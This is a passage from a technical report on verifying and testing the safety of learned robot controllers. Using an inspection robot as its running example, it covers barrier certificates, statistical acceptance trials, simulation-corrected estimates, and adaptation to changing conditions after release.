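If random disturbances can occasionally be very large, no controller can guarantee safety with certainty. A probabilistic certificate limits the chance of failure instead. Let $B$ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If its expected value never rises from one decision to the next, then

$$\Pr(\text{ever reaching an unsafe state from } x_0) \le B(x_0)$$

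If $B$ starts at 0.01, its average can never exceed 0.01, so it can reach 1 in at most 1 per cent of runs. The proof must count leaving the modelled region as unsafe.

Such certificates still cover only small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns them for a pendulum with two state variables and for random growth processes with three to five.

Another type of probability comes from sampling. GS and colleagues describe Probably Approximate Safety verification, which builds a barrier certificate from sampled scenarios and bounds the probability of an unsafe transition. Each transition is a single decision, so a bound of 0.1 per cent per transition allows, by the union bound, a failure probability of up to 50 per cent over the inspection robot's 500 decisions. The per-transition bound also depends on the sampled scenarios resembling those in the plant.

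### The largest systems verified so far

The table lists some of the largest published proofs for learned controllers. A planar quadrotor is a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane.

| System | Source | State variables | What the proof shows | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | *Two-Stage Learning* | 4 | Returns close to upright | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | *Two-Stage Learning* | 6 | Stays within a set of states | 58 hours |
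| Planar quadrotor | Shi and colleagues | 6 | Returns to hovering | 49 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | Shi and colleagues | 8 | Returns to hovering | 0.8 hours |
| Oscillators on a power grid | Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 | Avoids unsafe states | 13 minutes |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, got their short times partly by reusing the boxes they had split the state space into during training. That training took another 1.5 to 2 hours. They also checked the condition only from one time step to the next, whereas *Two-Stage Learning* proved it in continuous time, where the bounds are harder to keep tight.

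The lidar result improved on *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which presented the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor without direct access to its full state. Shi and colleagues verified a region 164 times as large in less than a tenth of the time. The region still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box they considered, but the box has eight dimensions, and a region covering 43 per cent of the range in each would have the same volume.

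*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified learned Lyapunov functions for a system of similar size, an industrial robot arm with eight state variables. In the slowest setting, its method took about 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, while the solver dReal had not finished after 12 hours.

The power-grid result in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) depends on the system being monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. The worst case in a box of states is then at one of its corners, so a few simulator runs can replace a search of the interior. The paper's case studies cover traffic, power grids, animal populations and protein production. A balancing robot is not monotone, because a larger lean to the right has to produce a stronger push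 to the left. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but they do not demonstrate this on a robot.

*Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model predictive control are the dominant methods for humanoid walking today. Humanoid policies are far larger than the robot controllers that have been verified. The squatting policy that Mestres and colleagues trained has over 160,000 parameters, while the quadrotor controllers that Shi and colleagues verified have fewer than 200, with eight neurons per hidden layer.

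The number of state variables is probably the harder obstacle. The verifier checked 2.7 billion boxes for the quadrotor with lidar, enough to cut each of the eight dimensions into about 15 slices. For a legged robot with 36 state variables, the same number of boxes would not be enough to cut every dimension in half. This comparison is rough because verifiers do not split dimensions evenly, but faster computers alone will not overcome the obstacle.

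When *Two-Stage Learning* moved to a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, its search often still found counterexamples after long training. The researchers simulated more than a million flights from the region they hoped to certify, and all returned to hovering, which is good evidence that the controller works but not a proof. Both quadrotor studies also modelled the machines with equations, so neither tested its proof on hardware.

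### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers infinitely many states, but it applies to the model, and a small error in the model can make the guarantee fail on the real robot. Suppose the inspection robot provably never crosses its limit in the model, but the real robot's feet slip forward by 1 mm per decision as it approaches the wall. At the limit, the network commands a speed of zero and the robot keeps creeping forward. After ten seconds it is 50 cm past the limit.

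Engineers can include such errors in the proof. If the policy could also make the robot back away, at a speed equal to its distance past the limit, the slipping would carry the robot at most 0.001/0.02 = 0.05 m too far. Engineers could then add 5 cm to the required clearance. Li and colleagues give a general theorem of this form, which divides the largest disturbance per step by $\kappa$. Engineers still have to know how large the disturbance can be, which is difficult when even the robot's official model is wrong, as with the H1 humanoid.

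*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a small neural network approximates the physics of a planar quadrotor. The verifier then doesn't have to handle trigonometric functions, but its proof applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone.

The property can also be wrong, as in the earlier case where the distance measure ignored the swinging leg. The proof gives no assurance outside the stated region, so if a shove tilts the robot beyond it, the robot may fall or recover perfectly.

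Camera input is the hardest part to specify. In the lidar example, a short formula calculates each reading from the drone's height and tilt, so the verifier can treat the sensor as part of the system. No such formula gives every image of a person standing a metre away. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. A box around one image, which lets each number vary slightly, covers small changes in brightness but not the same person in a different coat. Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed in 2022 to verify image-based controllers using generative models, which produce artificial images. Such a proof covers only images that the generative model can produce.

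### Which proofs to attempt first

Proofs are still useful because a robot's safety often depends on a component much smaller than its policy. The inspection robot's braking filter uses only two state variables, its distance to a person and its speed. When the robot brakes at 3 m/s², this distance shrinks exactly as fast as the braking distance, so the margin $h$ from the previous section stays constant. This proves that, at every speed and distance, a robot with $h \ge 0$ can stop before it comes within 0.3 m of a stationary person, whatever the walking policy proposes.

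The team should prove this first, then make the model more realistic by adding friction, reaction time and the person's speed as variables with stated ranges. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the verifier would return a counterexample on wet tiles. The robot can brake at only about 1 m/s² there, so at full speed and zero margin, $h$ falls at about 1 m/s. The team can then use the lower braking rate in the formula or keep the robot off floors with a friction coefficient below 0.31.

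The team could sensibly verify the stopping manoeuvre second, using reachability analysis over its 25 decisions and a simplified model of the body. It can also verify small learned components, such as a barrier function with four or five inputs. It cannot verify the full walking policy, so it cannot prove that the legs will produce 3 m/s² whenever the filter commands it, and has to measure how often they fail to.

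## Estimating the failure rate from trials

To estimate how often the inspection robot fails, for example by not braking as commanded, the team has to run trials, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could be given the results.

Published trials are often too few or too loosely described for estimating a failure rate. Researchers usually report a success rate from 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found a trial count in only 70, though the survey may have missed some. It found a success criterion in 98, but no two were the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object for 20 seconds, and another if it held the object for half a second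 in simulation.

### Setting up an acceptance test

The team should settle the rules before the first trial:

1. Define a failed episode. The inspection robot fails if it does not reach its gauge in time, falls, exceeds its budget of unsafe steps or comes within 0.3 m of a person while moving.
2. State the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the robot may work. It might cover dry and damp floors, loads up to 10 kg and aisles at least 2 m wide.
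3. Draw the conditions for each trial at random from that range, in the proportions expected at the plant.
4. Fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed.
5. Run every trial, count every failure, and report the highest failure rate that the result cannot rule out.

The definition covers both the task and the constraint, so a robot cannot pass by staying in its dock.

Random sampling gives an upper limit on the failure rate across the whole mixture of conditions, not for each condition separately. If 5 per cent of the plant's floor is wet, about 15 of 299 trials take place there. Even if all 15 succeed, the failure rate on wet floors could be as high as 18 per cent. A team that needs a limit for wet floors alone has to run a full set of trials on them.

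### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose the robot fails $k$ times in $N$ independent trials. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a result this good or better would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = \delta$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so in the long run no more than 5 per cent of tests give a bound below the true failure rate. The calculation is valid for any number of trials, unlike the usual textbook margin of error, which shrinks to zero when the robot has no failures, even if it has run only 20 trials.

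With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains:

$$(1-p)^N = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds at 95 per cent confidence when $N$ is large. The exact formula gives a bound of 13.9 per cent for 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent for 50. It also gives the limits quoted earlier, 45 per cent for five clean runs and 26 per cent for ten.

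The table shows how many trials the team needs to support a given failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Rate of at most 5% | Rate of at most 1% | Rate of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing no failures keeps the test short but often rejects a good robot. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the team runs 473 trials and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this robot drops to 8 per cent. At a minute per trial, including the reset, the longer test adds about three hours.

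The same trials can be used to check a budget on the average cost, counted as unsafe steps per episode. If 299 episodes contain no unsafe steps, then at 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of episodes contain any. Each episode has 500 steps, so at the same confidence the expected cost is at most 0.01 × 500 = 5 unsafe steps per episode.

### From episodes to hours

A low failure rate per episode can still mean frequent failures. At 0.1 per cent, a robot working in ten-second episodes fails about once every 2.8 hours, or nearly three times per eight-hour shift. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, or about a year for 15 robots working single shifts.

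The team can test braking in far less time by running only the moments when the robot has to stop. Suppose somebody steps into its path once per eight-hour shift. If 2,995 trial stops all succeed, the robot fails in at most 0.1 per cent of stops, or one in 1,000 shifts (8,000 hours). At a minute each, the trials take about 50 hours, whereas ordinary running would need 24,000 failure-free hours to support the same claim. The estimate holds only if the team knows how often people step out and the trial stops vary in speed, floor surface and timing as real ones do.

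### CORE-RL: an acceptance test for policies from a vendor

GS and colleagues applied this kind of test to 12 simulated policies in October 2026. For each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a quadruped, a car and a point robot, they trained one policy with each of four methods. Every policy then ran for 10,000 episodes without added noise. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a cost of 100. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 90 per cent confidence, was at most 5 per cent.

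Ten of the 12 failed. The table shows some of the results.

| Robot and training method | Task failures | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Rejected |
| Quadruped, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accepted |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Rejected |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Rejected |
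| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accepted |

The car trained with PPO never failed its task but went over budget in almost a fifth of episodes. The car trained with PPO-Lagrangian would have passed a test of safety alone, even though it failed its task in a tenth of episodes. The TRPO-Lagrangian car narrowly missed the threshold. Its true failure rate may be 5 per cent or lower, but 10,000 episodes were too few to rule out a higher rate.

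The researchers next added noise to the policies' observations and actions. For random noise, they tested levels of 0, 5 and 10 per cent of each variable's range, which gives nine combinations. They ran another 10,000 episodes for each combination and raised the confidence level of each bound so that all nine would hold simultaneously with 90 per cent confidence. The combinations that pass make up the policy's operational design domain.

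This correction increases the number of trials needed. If the inspection robot's team wants 95 per cent confidence that all nine conditions meet a 1 per cent limit, each condition needs 517 failure-free trials instead of 299.

Observation noise caused most of the failures. With normally distributed noise at 5 per cent of the range, the accepted quadruped policy failed in 92 per cent of episodes instead of 0.8 per cent. None of these episodes went over budget, so a safety-only test would have accepted the policy. The point robot's failure rate rose to 39 per cent. Its policy passed only in the three combinations without observation noise, though it tolerated action noise of up to 10 per cent. Every real sensor has some noise, and the grid does not show how much observation noise below 5 per cent this policy could tolerate.

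The car was also tested with different masses, friction, delays and layouts. Changing mass and friction by 25 per cent barely affected the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, but a mildly altered layout raised its failure rate from 4.6 to 19 per cent. The paper's main text describes this policy as unreliable under delays, but in the detailed results it passed in seven of the 12 delay conditions, including all six with a delay of two or five steps. Delays slightly reduced the number of episodes over budget, which was enough to bring the bound under 5 per cent.

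Whether a policy is accepted also depends heavily on the cost budget. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25, but the test allowed 100. When GS and colleagues tested the TRPO-Lagrangian policies against a budget of 25, the average upper bound on the failure rate across the noise conditions was between 46 and 85 per cent, depending on the task and type of noise.

Their limits on average reward are less useful. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin proportional to the range of possible values:

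$$\text{margin} = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. The point robot's average return was about 22, but its guaranteed minimum was −278, because the margin of 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000. A tighter range would have given a more informative limit.

All this noise was simulated and the study used no hardware, so its bounds apply only to the simulator. A buyer can use the procedure to reject a bad policy early but still needs trials on the real robot. Each method also had only one training run per task, so the results describe these particular policies, not the methods in general.

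### Combining simulation with hardware trials

Simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones if the simulator predicts which real trials will go well. Badithela and colleagues repeat each hardware trial in simulation under matching conditions, then use the differences to correct a larger set of simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

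where $y_i$ is the score in real trial $i$, $f_i$ is the score in its simulated counterpart and $f_j$ are the scores in $N$ further simulated trials. For example, suppose the inspection robot fails in 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 60 paired trials, it fails three times in reality and twice in simulation. The correction adds 1.7 percentage points, giving an estimated failure rate of 3.7 per cent.

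The method saves trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired tests per experiment and graded scores between 0 and 1. With a correlation of 0.72, it saved over 25 per cent of the hardware trials. A different policy had a correlation of 0.59, and the method saved over 20 per cent. When the same policy started from easier positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

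Additional simulated trials improve the estimate only up to a point. In one experiment with up to 50,000 additional simulated trials, the most efficient version of the method stopped improving by about 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired tests.

These experiments estimated the average score of policies trained by imitation, not the rate of a rare accident, for which the method is much less useful. After 60 real trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 4.9 per cent. More simulated episodes cannot rule this out without some assumption about the simulator's accuracy, because the real robot may fail in a way that never occurs in the simulator.

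Learned video simulators, which predict camera images from the robot's actions, could supply the simulated half of each pair. Badithela and colleagues note that engineers can quickly set up new scenes in them from text or images, but that the models can generate events that would not happen and still have difficulty reproducing real-world dynamics. They leave measuring the correlation with real trials to future work, so it is unknown how many real trials these simulators would save. A ranking of conditions by difficulty, like the one in the earlier Gemini Robotics study, helps the team choose what to test on hardware but does not provide a failure rate.

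### Stopping early and grading the result

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. The evidence $X$ starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ between 0 and 1, the tester updates it:

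$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

The stake $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the tester must set it before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. With pass-or-fail scores and a stake of 0.5, a win for the new policy multiplies $X$ by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged, so eight wins without a loss are enough to pass 20.

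The researchers applied this and similar sequential tests to recorded trials of robot arms on five tasks. Sequential testing would have saved 16 to 25 per cent of the original experiment's 500 hardware trials with pass-or-fail scores, and about 45 per cent with graded scores, which gave credit for completing part of a task. On a similar set of simulated tasks, graded scores saved about 70 per cent. In an apple-cutting task, sequential testing distinguished the two policies after 29 trials each with graded scores, but could not after 50 with pass-or-fail scores.

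However, graded scores can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose the team scores the inspection robot by its closest distance to a person. One policy always stays 1.1 m away. Another stays 2 m away in 99 per cent of episodes and hits someone in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, so it would do better in a test on graded scores. The team should use graded scores to choose between versions during development, and count failures separately when deciding whether to release one.

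The team can use the same mathematics to test whether one policy's failure rate is below a fixed limit, which a comparison of two policies does not show. For a limit of 1 per cent, suppose a failure halves $X$ and a clean trial multiplies it by 1.00505. If the true rate is 1 per cent or more, $X$ again does not grow on average. With no failures, the policy passes after 595 trials, and each failure adds about 138 more. The minimum of 595 is about twice the 299 trials of the fixed test, but the team does not have to start again after a failure.

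### Searching for rare failures

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 episodes, random simulation wastes nearly all its time on episodes in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the episode with conditions $x_i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the real probability of those conditions, and $q$ is their probability in the simulator.

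Suppose the inspection robot fails in half of the episodes in which the floor is wet and somebody steps out in front of it, and never otherwise. If 1 per cent of floors are wet and someone steps out in 2 per cent of episodes, independently of the floor, the failure rate is 0.01 per cent. The team makes each condition occur independently in half of the simulated episodes. In 1,000 episodes, about 250 have both conditions and 125 fail. The team weights each failure by the real probability of both conditions divided by the simulated probability, which is 0.0002/0.25 = 0.0008. The estimate is therefore 125 × 0.0008 / 1,000, or 0.01 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.4 million episodes to be as precise.

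The saving depends on knowing the real probabilities. If 3 per cent of floors are wet instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the estimate is three times too low. Failures that the team did not anticipate can also change the estimate sharply. A single fall on a dry floor with nobody around would have a weight of 3.9, enough to raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.4 per cent.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without requiring the team to guess their causes. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls disturbances in the simulator, such as the timing of a slip or a person's path, and earns reward for making the robot fail through a likely sequence of events. This produces a set of plausible failures but not a failure rate, because the algorithm steers the episodes towards failure.

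Both techniques reduce the number of simulated episodes needed, but not the number of hardware trials, and errors in the simulator affect their results. Badithela and colleagues cite earlier work that used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy, and warn that a poor model of real conditions can bias the resulting guarantee. The inspection robot's team can repeat the worst simulated failures on hardware with a dummy, but should leave those trials out of the randomly sampled acceptance test.

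### What makes the numbers wrong

Correlated trials give less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the team runs 30 trials on each of ten floors, and each floor either always makes the robot fail or never does. If all 300 trials succeed, the team has only ten independent results, and the bound is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Cutting one long walk into ten-second episodes causes the same problem, because the battery, the floor and the people nearby hardly change between episodes. The team should change floors, robots, people and days as often as it can and, when it cannot, count each group of similar trials as one trial.

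A fixed-sample bound is also invalid if the team stops when the results look good. Suppose the team plans to accept the robot after 299 trials without a failure, but sees one and extends the test to 473 trials, then sees a second and extends it to 628. Each pass mark in the table carries a 5 per cent risk of accepting a robot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, but trying all three in turn raises the risk to about 9 per cent. GS and colleagues similarly suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, but their formula assumes that the number of episodes is fixed in advance. A team that wants to decide when to stop as results come in needs a sequential test.

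Retesting after tuning raises the risk of approving a bad policy, as does testing a series of candidates from simulation. The team can limit this risk by dividing the permitted risk of a wrong approval among the versions. If it plans ten tests and allows a 0.5 per cent risk in each, the total stays below 5 per cent, and each version needs 528 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Each version also needs fresh test conditions, and the team should report how many versions it tested.

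The bound also may not hold if conditions in the plant differ from those in the trials. Suppose the robot fails in 10 per cent of episodes on wet floors and never elsewhere. If 5 per cent of the trials take place on wet floors, its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, within a limit of 1 per cent. If melting snow raises the share of episodes on wet floors to 40 per cent, the failure rate rises to 4 per cent, even though neither the robot nor its policy has changed. The team should record how often each condition occurs after deployment and recalculate the rate when the proportions change. If the robot changes, the old trials may no longer apply.

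## When the robot or its surroundings change after release

Acceptance trials test a robot and a plant as they are at the time, but both keep changing afterwards. The rubber on the robot's feet wears smooth, somebody spills coolant, and the workers get used to the robot. A setting is non-stationary if its dynamics, costs or surroundings change over time.

When the robot or its surroundings change, a policy can fail in the same ways as in any other unfamiliar environment. The added difficulty is that the robot does not immediately know about the change, such as a different floor surface, so for a while it acts as if nothing had happened. Tomashevskiy distinguishes two ways in which this becomes unsafe. The robot may keep satisfying a constraint that no longer fits the conditions, or it may have the right constraint but too little time to change its behaviour.

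### Which assumptions each change breaks

| Change | Training assumed | Exploration assumed | The filter assumed | The proof assumed | The trials assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wear, such as smoother feet | The simulators cover the robot's grip | Old data still describe the robot | Braking at 3 m/s² | Errors within a stated bound | The robot in use is like the one tested |
| Sudden damage, such as a seized joint | All motors work | The fallback policy is safe | The legs can carry out corrections | The equations of motion hold | Faults are as rare as in the trials |
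| Changed surroundings, such as a spill | Floors and layouts resemble the plant's | Earlier results still apply | A known braking rate | Friction within a stated range | Conditions keep their proportions |
| People who adapt to the robot | People move as in the simulator | People react as they did before | A limit on how fast people approach | The same limit | People step out as often as before |
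| A new requirement, such as a wider clearance | The cost measures the right thing | The budget is right | A limit of 0.3 m | The property is right | A failure means the same thing |

Slow wear is easy to miss because the change in any single shift is too small to notice. The filter's braking rate requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.31, and new feet on dry concrete have 0.6. If the coefficient falls by 0.001 per shift, the margin is gone after 290 shifts. Sudden damage is more obvious, but it can disable both the main policy and its fallback, because they use the same legs.

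People may change their behaviour because the robot is safe. The earlier estimate of braking failures assumed that somebody stepped into the robot's path once a shift, so brakes that failed once in 1,000 stops failed once in 1,000 shifts. Workers who come to expect the robot to stop may start to cut in front of it. If they do so ten times a shift, the same brakes fail once in 100 shifts.

When a robot keeps learning after release, exploration methods such as SOOPER become less uncertain as data accumulate. After 10,000 recorded stops on a dry floor, the model's uncertainty about braking is low, and it stays low when the floor gets wet, even though the predictions are now wrong. Engineers can make the robot discard old data, but it then stays more cautious than it needs to be when conditions are stable.

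If a new requirement raises the clearance from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, the team only has to edit one number in the filter, but the filter will then correct the policy more often because the policy learned to walk with the old limit. The acceptance trials also counted failures by the old limit. The team can at least rescore them if it logged distances and not just passes and failures.

### A spill and half a second

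Suppose somebody steps out one metre ahead of the inspection robot as it walks at 1.5 m/s. The robot has 0.7 m to spare before it reaches the 0.3 m limit. On a dry floor it brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 0.375 m. A fresh spill halves the braking rate to 1.5 m/s², and it now needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 0.75 \text{ m}$$

The robot stops 25 cm from the person, 5 cm closer than the limit allows, although the filter calculated a comfortable margin for a dry floor. Slowing slightly to 1.4 m/s would have been enough, because the robot would then have needed only 0.65 m to stop, but it had to know about the spill before the person appeared. If it takes 25 decisions to recognise a slippery floor, it travels 0.75 m at full speed before it does so.

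Detection delay also matters when a change makes violations more likely without making one certain. Let the chance of a violation rise to 0.002 per decision, and let the robot need 25 decisions to detect the change. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation before any response is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{25} \approx 0.049$$

About 4.9 per cent of such changes therefore cause a violation that no later response can prevent. With one such change per shift, that would mean about 12 violations in a year of 250 shifts. The proportion is 2 per cent with a delay of 10 decisions and 18 per cent with a delay of 100.

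These changes barely raise the average cost. Each one adds an expected 0.05 unsafe steps to a shift of 2,880 episodes, so a team that watches only the average will probably conclude that the robot copes well.

### What the theory of changing constraints limits

A standard CMDP has fixed dynamics, rewards and costs. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let all three change over time. Their method is primal-dual, like the Lagrangian methods used in training. Theories of this kind measure change by a variation budget, which adds up the differences between successive episodes. For the dynamics $P_n$ in episode $n$, a typical form is

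$$B = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \|P_{n+1} - P_n\|$$

with similar sums for reward and cost. Two totals then describe how well the learner keeps up. In this report's notation, their usual forms are

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (J_n^* - J_n), \qquad \text{long-run violation} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} (C_n - d)\Big)$$

Here $J_n$ and $C_n$ are the expected reward and cost in episode $n$, and $J_n^*$ is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve in that episode within the budget. The benchmark $J_n^*$ can therefore change as the environment changes.

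Ding and Lavaei bound total dynamic regret and total constraint violation for environments with a finite table of states, and for larger environments whose dynamics have a particular linear form. In one of the tabular cases, a parameter set between 1/3 and 1/2 controls the trade-off between regret and violation. Wei and colleagues published algorithms for the same problem in 2023 that do not learn a model of the environment. None of this theory applies to a policy network on a walking robot.

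The more basic limitation is that the totals don't show when unsafe steps occur. Suppose the inspection robot has a budget of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, or 288 per shift. It averages 0.05 in 2,870 episodes and 14 in the ten episodes after a spill. The safe episodes offset the dangerous ones, bringing the total to 283.5. The long-run violation is therefore zero, even though the robot spent 140 steps too close to people in under two minutes.

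Adding up only the excesses, without letting safe episodes offset them, would reveal the burst. But a bound on that total applies to the whole period, not to each episode. If the bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, even if later spills are as dangerous as earlier ones.

The variation budget a change uses up is also the same whether the change is fast or slow. A friction coefficient that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 uses up the same amount in one step as over 300 shifts, although the slow fall leaves the team more than a year to replace the feet. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the variation budget grows in proportion to time, and bounds of this type no longer show that the average violation shrinks.

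### Forgetting how to be safe

Training a policy for new conditions can make it unsafe in the old ones, because its network uses the same weights for both. For example, training a walking robot on wet floors also changes how it walks on dry ones.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, measured this forgetting in Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross ice without falling into holes. They trained a policy with PPO on one layout, continued training on a second, and then tested it on the first again. The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid. A critical state is one in which at least one action is unsafe.

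| Update method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary training, the policy still chose safely in 88 per cent of the critical states, but 90 per cent of its episodes were unsafe because its route passed through the remaining critical states. In a second grid world, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, the updated policies also became unsafe in some states, but their routes on the old layout happened to miss those states. Testers therefore need to start some episodes from difficult states as well as watch the usual route.

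Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. It reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it, because a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A safety filter can prevent the resulting accidents, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that it may also hide the forgetting. The team should therefore test each update in simulation both with and without the filter.

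### SafeAdapt's certified updates

SafeAdapt works out in advance how far each weight can move before the policy might choose an unsafe action in the old task:

1. List every critical state and its safe actions.
2. Find a large box of weight values around the old policy's weights, $\theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \le \theta \le \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha$, in which every policy provably chooses a safe action in each of those states.
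3. Train on the new task with PPO, and after each update move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

For example, if a weight is 0.80 and its permitted change is 0.10, an update to 0.95 is cut back to 0.90. The proof uses interval arithmetic, as in network verification, but the intervals cover the weights instead of the inputs.

It checks whether the total probability the policy gives to a state's $m$ safe actions exceeds $m/(m+1)$. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the policy exceeds it, at least one safe action has a probability above 25 per cent and the unsafe one has less than 25 per cent, so a robot that always takes the most probable action will choose a safe one.

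The guarantee holds throughout the update, so nobody has to retest the policy on the old task to know that it is still safe there. But the guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, a correct label for every unsafe action, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. The box may also contain no policy that does the new task well. On a larger, eight-by-eight grid, performance on the new task dropped slightly.

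For the inspection robot, the method could suit a small planner that chooses between aisles, but not the walking policy, whose states it could not list. It also certifies only the old task. That is useful when a wet floor will dry again, but much less useful when the robot's feet have worn, because the old task no longer describes the robot accurately.

### Losing the ability to learn

After many updates, a network can also become worse at learning from new data, an effect called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied it in experiments that included a simulated ant-like robot on ground with changing friction. Juliani and Ash (2024) studied it in on-policy methods, the family that includes PPO. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, cites both studies as evidence that the capacity to adapt can itself decline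 or vary.

After many updates, the policy may therefore take longer to recover than it did when tested at release. The team can check by training the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same data from the new conditions. If the fresh network ends up clearly better, the old one has probably lost plasticity, and the team should retrain from scratch. Holding the weights in place reduces forgetting, but it also makes new skills harder to learn.

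### Adjusting the filter while the robot works

The robot can also leave the policy's weights alone and update its estimate of the current conditions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for hidden quantities such as mass and friction. Before release, they train a set of networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$ whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

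$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

As the robot moves, a least-squares fit to recent data gives the coefficients $b_i$. The calculation is quick because the networks stay fixed. The policy receives the coefficients as extra inputs, much as the policy in rapid motor adaptation receives its estimate, and the shield uses the same model to check actions.

When the robot is near a hazard, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the clearance after each. It subtracts an error margin from each prediction and picks at random among the best actions that still have clearance. If none do, it takes the least bad one. The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past errors to set a range for the next. With 99 recorded errors and a target miss rate of 2 per cent, the margin is the 98th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts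 the margin as new errors arrive.

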